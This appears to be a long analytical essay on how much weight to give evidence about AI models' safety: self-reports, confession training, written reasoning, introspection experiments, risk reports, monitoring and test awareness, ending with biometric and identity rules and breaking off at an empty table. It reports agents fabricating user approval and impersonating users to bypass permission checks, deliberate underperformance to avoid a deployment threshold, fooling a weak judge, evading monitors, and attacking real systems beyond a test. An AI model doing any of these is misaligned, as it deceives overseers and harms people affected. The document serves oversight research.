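Labels can make an accidental reading more persuasive. During one training task, a software bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a pattern labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label only summarises the kinds of text that usually activate the pattern, so it doesn't show that the model felt guilty. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a coherent human interpretation without playing the corresponding role in the model's computation.

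Barez and colleagues treat even careful findings as only the best explanation that current evidence supports. In one line of research, a 2024 account replaced a 2023 account of how small networks learned a type of algebra, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete. A finding from an automated search should therefore count as a hypothesis until someone has validated it. Besides causal tests, their standards for validation include checking that the result holds for new random seeds and rephrased inputs, measuring how much of the behaviour it explains, and testing whether it helps people predict what the model will do.

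Negative results need the same caution. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report what share they examined and claim only that they found no such mechanism there. A developer that cites a negative result to support releasing a model should also show that the same method finds deception in models known to have it.

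## Self-reports: what a model says about itself

Probes and other readouts require access to a model's activations. Asking the model is much easier, and it may also have information about its own work that nobody else has checked. But training shapes a model's answers about itself as much as its other answers, so the model may give a reassuring reply only because training rewarded such replies.

Self-reports fall into four kinds, which need different checks.

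| Self-report | Example | Accurate if | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "I'm 80% sure" | Answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time | Compare many answers with an answer key |
| Account of actions | "I ran all the tests" | It matches what the model did and leaves out nothing important | Read the logs |
| Written reasoning | The working a model writes before it answers | It contains the considerations that led to the answer | Change the text or the considerations and see what happens to the answer |
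| Internal states or goals | "I have no hidden goal" | It is true, and would have been different if the state were different | Put a known state into the model and ask |

A model's stated confidence can pass the check in the table without helping anyone decide which answers to verify. If a model gets 70% of questions right and always states 70% confidence, for example, the figure is accurate but the same for every answer. To be helpful, confidence also has to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong.

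A model can also express low confidence by declining to answer. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anyone who had learned how far to trust Mythos 5 when it answered rather than declined would have to learn this again for Mythos 5.1.

### Accounts of what the model did

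A model's reports of its own actions are the easiest to check, because software can record what an agent does. Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted its actions. On tasks shared by several models, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.59% of episodes from Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared.

The true rate is probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases. The 0.18% is also a share of all episodes, including many in which the model presumably had nothing to hide. If the model did something worth hiding in 1 episode in 100, and all the false reports came from those episodes, it lied in 18% of them.

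Some of the false accounts in the system card concern permission. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In one case, a user told the model to "post" a code review. Fable 5.1 delegated the job to a second agent, which refused because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with a message in which it posed as the user, claimed to have written the review personally, and told the agent not to ask for confirmation. Auto mode blocked the command.

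In another case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. In a third case, it was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

Workarounds like the first two appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and erratic behaviour like the third in fewer than 1 in 100,000. Anthropic says the workarounds were meant to finish the user's task, not to serve any goal of the model's own, but an invented approval defeats an approval check whatever the motive. The check in the second case accepted a claim from the agent that software could have checked against the user's messages. Auto mode's classifier avoids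 this weakness by reading the user's messages and ignoring the agent's explanations.

### Confession training

Logs don't show every shortcut, so it would help if models volunteered them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting a report, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

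Ordinary training combines many aims in one reward, which can favour a confident guess over an honest admission of uncertainty. In confession training, a separate reward model scores the model's self-report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get another by admitting it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The total includes cases with no violation, so the share of violations it failed to disclose is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that the model was "very likely" to confess when it misbehaved.

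In a further experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. It could have learned to fool the judge in its confessions too, but they became more honest during training, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of its failures.

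*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the expected reward for each choice. Suppose a hard coding problem gives the model a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, lying might still fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact line where the model cheated. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. The argument depends on the model knowing that it cheated and on the judge being able to confirm it.

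A follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a definite failure instead of saying it was unsure. This could mean the model became more honest, or that it checked its work more carefully. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, so the tests provide little evidence about a model that is trying to hide something.

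Results on one test got worse after training. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most cases where its self-report appeared to fail, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold. An overseer would have learned what the model did but not why, which they would need to know to predict what it will do next.

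Related work suggests that training a model to admit small things can lead it to admit larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to admit when they had given false answers to simple factual questions. Questioning these models when they had hidden objectives detected the objectives almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms). Models without the training always lied in response to the same questions.

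Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that this method leads models to make more factual mistakes on questions like those used in training, possibly because half of the first answers in the training examples are lies. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids the problem by training honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work, whereas confession training changes the weights the model uses for everything.

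### Written reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read this text without asking for a confession, and it may reveal things they would not have thought to ask about. For example, Fable 5.1's reasoning showed its plan to pose as the user. The model wrote that the second agent had refused because a message from another agent isn't consent, and that an opening message might pass for the user's instruction.

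Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) expresses little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete or accurate, because studies have found many cases of models leaving out important, unflattering information. It claims only that if a topic doesn't appear in Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, the model probably isn't doing complex step-by-step reasoning about it.

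The claim rests on how models compute. A model produces each token by running once through its layers, called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so one pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. For a longer chain of reasoning, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model might decide to give a wrong answer without writing anything about it, but planning a twenty-step attack that way would be much harder if each step depended on the one before.

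Two findings support this. Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it, so the model seems to rely on the text. And when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, it did just as well, so the original wording didn't contain a hidden code that the model needed. The model gains a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", which means it can compute some things unrelated to the text. But that computation has to happen almost entirely in parallel, which makes it much weaker.

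The paraphrase test covered only mathematics, and Anthropic has not broadly tested which dangerous tasks the model can do without written reasoning. Some of these tasks, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may need very little of it. A technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic doesn't know how much effect it had. The later Mythos 5.1 is better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it will be harder to monitor.

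Innocent-looking reasoning is decent evidence against an elaborate secret plan, but poor evidence against a simple bad act such as deleting a folder without permission, which takes one command and hardly any thought.

### Reports of internal states and goals

A model's reports about its internal state are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by creating the state. In these experiments, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and used the difference as a pattern for the concept of bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

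An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought and correctly named the concept before the word had appeared in its output. If the word had already appeared, the model could have worked out the concept by reading its own text. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Claude models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, often gave false alarms.

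A report can depend on the model's internal state and still be false. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it said the word was intentional. It apparently based its answer on those activations, which the injection had made misleading.

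Other researchers have replicated the basic result in open models, with some complications. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen3 reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's best figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection.

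When Qwen3 named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Injections also made Qwen3 more likely to say yes to other questions. At one setting where detection worked well, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so this bias doesn't explain the whole effect. An overseer who got a report like this would therefore have some reason to investigate but little reason to believe the details.

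A denial is even weaker evidence, because training and prompts strongly affect whether a model will report anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. After the researchers suppressed the activation pattern behind its refusals, it detected 63.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. A denial's likelihood ratio, as evidence that nothing had been injected, was about 1.1 for the original model (100% / 89.2%) and 2.6 for the altered one (92.7% / 36.2%). In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any increase in false alarms, partly by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

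An injected word is also very different from a hidden goal. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) came closer in *Did you lie?* by training 13 models to conceal something. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine word forms when translating the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning contained both the belief and the plan to deny it.

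The researchers then tested four lie detectors, scoring each by the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.50. The three that used activations or output probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models simply told to lie, but scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed, which made their lies easier to detect this way. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, in which case its denial would be honest but false.

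### Whether an admission should count for more than an assurance

The basic case for giving an agent's admissions more weight than its assurances is that false admissions are less likely. An agent may report that everything went well whether it deleted the right folder or the wrong one, but few agents that deleted the right folder would report a mistake.

The main reason to believe a person's confession is that confessing goes against their self-interest, although American courts still require independent evidence to support it. Confession training deliberately removes the penalty for confessing and rewards the model for honest admissions, so that reason doesn't apply to a model trained this way.

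The better argument is that admissions are easier to check. A reviewer can check "I edited the test file" by looking at one file, but as *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* points out, "This is fine" is as hard to verify as the original work. If a model confesses to a minor fault, its claim that this was the worst thing it did is just as hard to verify, because confirming the minor fault gives a reviewer almost no evidence about whether there was a larger one.

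Models also make false confessions. Cooney and colleagues found that one older model falsely admitted to hidden traits on 17.5% to 20% of questions, while newer models did so on 0% to 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model trained on the outputs of a harmless one gave a specific and sinister confession about maximising engagement and collecting data, though nobody had given it these goals. The details of the confession depended largely on what the question asked.

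The table shows how much this matters for three imaginary models. The first two false-confession rates come from the ranges that Cooney and colleagues found, and the other rates are invented.

| | Admits real faults | Admits faults it didn't commit | Likelihood ratio of an admission | Likelihood ratio of a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and careful | 90% | 2.5% | 36 | 9.8 |
| Candid but suggestible | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 8 |
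| Secretive | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 1.05 |

An admission from the secretive model is fairly strong evidence of a fault, but its denial is nearly useless as evidence that the fault is absent. For the suggestible model, a denial is stronger evidence than an admission. Admissions are therefore more informative than denials for models that conceal faults and rarely invent them, but not for all models.

Training that rewarded admissions whether or not they were true would make a model more suggestible. OpenAI rewards accuracy instead, and Barak and colleagues found that training changed little in cases where the model had done nothing wrong, which suggests that it didn't cause many false confessions. But a judge that gives too much credit for detail could still reward invented admissions.

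Overseers often can't tell whether a model is hiding faults or is honest and has none to report, because it would give the same denial in either case. It is safer to give the denial only as much weight as it would deserve from a model that hides its faults, at least until tests show that the model admits faults it has a reason to hide.

An admission can justify a pause even if it is probably false, just as a doubtful alarm from a judge or a probe can. If 1 session in 100 contains a fault, only about 4% of the suggestible model's admissions would be true. Checking them would still make sense if missing a fault were more than about 20 times as bad as running a check.

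A model's confession that it has a particular goal would not be enough on its own to justify retraining or withdrawing it. Before doing either, a developer could put the same questions to similar models known not to have the goal and see how many of them also confess.

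## Anthropic's risk reports: many signals, one deployment decision

In its risk reports, Anthropic combines test results, monitoring records, interpretability readouts and self-reports into a single rating. The April 2026 update covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using heavily for its own coding and research and had offered to a small number of outside customers.

The update covers harm the model might do on its own inside an organisation that relies on it, mainly Anthropic. For example, the model might sabotage safety research or copy itself to an outside server. Neither would be a catastrophe in itself, but each could make a later one more likely. The update does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

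### Would the model try, and would it succeed?

For this kind of harm to happen, the model has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed:

probability of harm = probability of an attempt × probability that an attempt succeeds

Anthropic separately assesses whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed, and calls these the two pillars of its estimate. For the first, it uses an alignment assessment (a set of tests for harmful tendencies), monitored use by its own staff, records of the model's training, and experience with earlier models. For the second, it examines its monitoring and security. Tests of how well the model can act in secret inform both assessments.

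Anthropic ranks only the training evidence by importance. It gives the most weight to its monitoring of training, because it expects the worst kinds of misalignment to leave visible signs there and found none serious enough to worry about. A check that no training task rewarded the model for seeking power comes second. Experience with earlier models comes last, and Anthropic gives it less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases. Anthropic considers the three together to be moderately strong protection.

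For the second pillar, another Claude model reads records of most staff sessions after the fact. In tests, it flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous behaviour and about 1% of ordinary traffic. But a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking the system and found a strategy that the monitor almost never detected. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find such a strategy without knowing how the monitoring works. The monitor therefore has no single miss rate, because the rate depends on what the model knows about the monitoring.

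Alarms also have to reach a person. Software discards about 95% of them, and a researcher sees around 30 summaries a week. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, four reached human review. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and the alarms this raised did not reach human review.

Anthropic argues that imperfect monitoring is still valuable against reversible harm, because a model that attacks at all will probably attack more than once. If the model decides independently whether to attack at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is never more than about 37%. If a monitor catches 70% of attacks and its misses are independent, two attacks both escape only 9% of the time. But if the model has found a method the monitor can't detect, the monitor will miss every repeat too. The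 argument is also weaker for irreversible harm, because one successful attack may be enough to cause it.

### Graded reasons and an ungraded step

In the update, Anthropic considers six ways the model could cause harm. For each one, it lists reasons to expect that the model won't cause that harm and grades each reason as weak or moderate.

| Possible harm | Moderate reasons | Weak reasons |
|---|---|---|
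| Doing safety research badly in many small ways | 2 | 2 |
| Sabotaging a few important experiments | 2 | 1 |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | 3 | 0 |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | 1 | 2 |
| Copying itself to an outside server | 2 | 2 |
| Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic | 1 | 3 |

None of the 21 reasons is graded strong. From these, Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

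Several weak safeguards can add up to good protection. If three safeguards each stop half of all attempts, and they fail for different reasons, one attempt in eight gets past all three. But Anthropic combines its grades by judgment, so a reader can see the 21 grades and the verdict but can't check how the grades led to it. Every row of the table also includes the model's probable lack of harmful intent, which rests largely on the same alignment assessment. If that assessment is wrong, all six rows get worse.

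The rating rose even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. Anthropic compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. In the threshold formula, better alignment raises the probability that an action is safe, but greater capability and freedom also raise the harm if it isn't.

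Anthropic's earlier decision to first give the model to its staff had rested on weaker evidence than the company realised. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task, and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" at the time.

### Keeping the tests out of training

As the experiments on judges showed, a signal becomes less informative once developers train a model to satisfy it. Machine learning developers routinely guard against a similar problem by dividing their data into three sets. They fit a model to the first, use the second to choose between versions, and keep the third, the test set, for a final check. If they keep adjusting the model to improve its test score, the score no longer predicts how the model will do on other data.

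Anthropic applies this idea to oversight. It treats audits, monitoring during training and monitoring after deployment as the test set, so it doesn't train the model against them. When one of them reveals a problem, researchers build a separate, simpler test that reproduces the problem and use it to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the test set nor the simpler test.

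For instance, after staff saw early versions of Mythos Preview delete things or extend their own access without permission, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, but did not model them on the situations where it had appeared. So if later versions behaved better in those situations, they had presumably learned something more general than how to pass a test.

The rule failed in one respect. The technical error exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward software in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing the model with those two might therefore not reveal any damage, since all three could have learned to write more presentable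 reasoning in the same way.

A test can also lose value even if the developer never trains on it. The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on the earlier Claude 4 system card, objects that Anthropic seemed to test many snapshots of a model, adjust the training, and release a version once enough tests passed. Suppose an audit passes every safe model and 20% of harmful ones, so that a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of safety. If a developer revises a harmful model four times, and each of the five versions has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one will pass 67% of the time. A pass by at least one version then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Finding the cause of a failure before fixing it reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it as long as audit results influence which version the developer releases.

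### When the evidence repeats itself

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, argued in August 2026 that such assessments are weaker evidence than Anthropic claims. It disputes that the assessment would probably have detected harmful goals if Mythos Preview had consistently pursued them. Redwood quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but omits that Anthropic holds this only "with moderate confidence". Redwood also says the assessments are not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, most of the reassurance comes from the low prior chance of a catastrophe, and the assessment will have to become much better before it can support the release of a more dangerous model.

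Anthropic's inference depends on the model being bad at keeping secrets. In one test, models had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When they wrote out long reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. That rate is still low, but a model with something to hide might fail such a test deliberately, which Anthropic considers unlikely but cannot rule out.

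The company has also tested its audits on models it trained to misbehave. The audits succeeded in three exercises and failed in the most recent one. In that exercise, the model inserted bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the auditors never created those conditions. The monitoring system did detect the behaviour. This is some of the best evidence in the update that the two pillars corroborate each other, although Anthropic had not trained the model to hide from monitors.

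How much several signals add to one depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose an audit, a probe and a review of staff sessions each pass every safe model and 20% of harmful ones, so that each pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of safety. If their errors are independent, a harmful model passes all three 0.8% of the time, and the combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the three signals always agree, the second and third add no evidence and the ratio stays at 5.

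Real signals probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of each signal's misses have the same cause, so that all three miss the same 10% of harmful models. The table uses an assumed 10% chance, before any tests, that the model is harmful.

| How the three signals err | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that a model passing all three is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 125 | 0.09% |
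| Half of each signal's misses share a cause | About 10 | 1.1% |
| Always together | 5 | 2.2% |

With a shared weakness of this size, a hundred more signals that have it could not raise the ratio above 10, and a single signal without it would help more.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every piece of research behind it is right. Each result is uncertain, and the uncertainties are connected because the studies share assumptions and methods and the researchers share biases. The paper is mainly about a future in which AI agents do most alignment research. Agents built from the same model would have even more in common, and might produce so many studies that nobody could trace the connections. In most sciences later work corrects such mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment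 could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models. To check for collusion, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some of which they chose without relying on a model's scores. They found few important misses by the graders and no sign that the graders had tampered with results. This makes a large blind spot less likely where the researchers looked, though people can overlook the same things as a model they trained.

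The pillars' failures may also be correlated. Suppose 2% of models that pass the audit would attempt harm, and monitoring misses 10% of attempts. If these failures were independent, the risk would be 0.2%. But a harmful model that passed the audit is probably unusually good at hiding, and if monitoring missed half of its attempts, the risk would be 1%.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings have become less reassuring over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and a report from early 2026 used almost the same words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) then raised the rating for this kind of misalignment from "very low" to "low". These words are as open to interpretation as the labels of the Admiralty Code, so a reader would have to guess what probability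 they stand for before comparing them with a threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Others include that widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, examines these claims in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He points out, as Anthropic acknowledges, that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. He also rejects the claim about preventing a catastrophe, because if widespread misalignment had gone undetected, Anthropic would have been wrong about so much that its safeguards would probably fail too. As with the pillars, the estimate for each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already gone wrong.

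Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Anthropic's list of possible harms, which had grown from six to eight. Having an answer to each listed harm is reassuring about unlisted ones only if the list was chosen without regard to the safeguards, like a test set. But Anthropic had been designing safeguards with the listed harms in mind.

Still, Anthropic handled its uncertainty sensibly. It argued that the risk was very low, but chose the higher rating because it was less sure of that argument than before. This resembles basing a decision on the unfavourable end of a range, and Mowshowitz agrees with the choice.

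Whether outside reviewers provide an independent signal depends on what they can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers in this position can find faults in the report's reasoning, but if Anthropic had missed an incident, they would have missed it too.

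METR had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data, when it reviewed a different part of the report, on AI systems that speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a developer has reached the threshold at which it promised to act. The August report also changed the wording of this threshold. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to alter or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, but thinks they should honour it anyway because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

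One model in the August report was for internal use only. This restriction protects the public from misuse, but it does little to prevent the harms in the April table, since a model used only inside the company can still sabotage research or poison training data.

### Tests that the model recognises

Readouts had suggested that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of its test conversations, which made its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. In April, Anthropic responded mainly by relying on records of monitored use by its staff. These records show what the model does in real work, even if it sometimes mistakes that work for a test. But ordinary work rarely includes the extreme situations in which a model might behave worst, so Anthropic still needs artificial tests for those.

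Test recognition has since become more common. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice by that model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In December, the UK's AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The 43% and 96% figures come from different tests and measure different things, since a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

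Suppose a harmful model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and otherwise misbehaves in a fifth of tempting situations. If it considers this in 96 of 100 scenarios, only the other four test it, and it would pass all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a safe model always passes, a clean record on all 100 scenarios would favor the model being safe over harmful by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4.

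Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like this. A harmless model can also wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It matters how much the suspicion changes a model's behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. For Mythos Preview, suppressing the patterns associated with tests moderately increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Repeating that experiment on each new model would help only if the method could also expose a model known to behave well just for the test.

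Bad behaviour in a test the model recognises as a test should count for more than good behaviour. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately switched on real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they trust.

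Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated copies of the exercise to test whether the model's behaviour could be excused by a belief that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

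### Withdrawing a permission

These incidents also exposed gaps in the second pillar. After a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. The scan had missed another set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

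The April update had warned that Anthropic's main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations and that the models' sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured. Yet it also cited the lack of warning signs in earlier models as reassuring, before anyone had found the January incident. That incident shows that warning signs can be missing from the record because nobody looked in the right place, though it does not show that Opus 4.6 had hidden goals.

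Anthropic and AISI responded by limiting what the models could do during tests. AISI stopped enabling internet access by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes changes to the company's containment and monitoring. It attributes the incidents partly to weak security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

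In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The company suspended access without first having to prove that Claude meant harm or revise its overall risk rating. Suspending access causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so fairly weak evidence of danger can justify it, much as a panel using GRADE can choose the safer option on low-certainty evidence. Withdrawing a model that customers depend on would be far more disruptive, so a developer would reasonably want stronger evidence first.

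Suspending live internet access can also weaken oversight, because it makes tests less like real work and models may find them easier to recognise. Anthropic could restore access gradually by starting with a short list of approved websites, logging every request and having someone outside the evaluation team check the logs. It could also set in advance how many test runs without an unauthorised action it would require before lengthening the list. If unauthorised actions occurred in 1 in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing none would be about 90% over 100 runs but only about 5% over 3,000.

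## Laws and proposals that state which evidence an AI action requires

Anthropic decided for itself how much evidence it needed before suspending its models' internet access. A law or technical standard can set such requirements before a developer is under pressure to meet a release date.

### Two people to confirm a match

The European Union's AI Act sets an evidence requirement for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires both to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". An explanatory passage of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the serious consequences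 of a wrong match as the reason for the rule and allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

Suppose a stadium scans 100,000 visitors, 10 of whom it has banned. The system flags all 10, but it also flags 0.1% of the others, or about 100 people. Each person who checks the matches confirms all the correct ones and mistakenly confirms a tenth of the wrong ones.

| Who checks the matches | Banned visitors confirmed | Other visitors confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are right |
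|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| One person | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Two people who err independently | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Two people who make the same mistakes | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The real figure for two people probably lies between the last two rows. Both people compare the same camera image with the same photograph, so a lookalike can fool both. An operator who has seen the system get many matches right may also trust it too readily. Article 14(5) requires separate checks, but it sets no maximum error rate for the people or the system.

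The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match does some of its worst harm in these areas, for example when it leads to an arrest. Acting on one person's check could be justified if a delay would let a violent suspect escape, but the exception is not limited to urgent cases.

The rule does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their designs change significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

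### Stronger proof of identity for riskier access

Online services have a more developed scheme for matching evidence to harm. Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, most recently NIST (2025), set out how sure federal agencies need to be that users are who they claim to be. The guidelines have separate levels for checking someone's identity at the start, checking that the same person is logging in, and accepting a login from another service.

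An agency first asks what harm an intruder could do. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* gives the example of a water treatment plant, where the agency would consider technicians, auditors and system administrators separately because each group can do different things. It would count harm to the people who drink the water as well as to users. The agency rates the overall harm for each group as low, moderate or high and uses that rating to choose a level. This table summarises the levels for the first identity check.

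| Level | What the check should protect against | What users can typically do |
|---|---|---|
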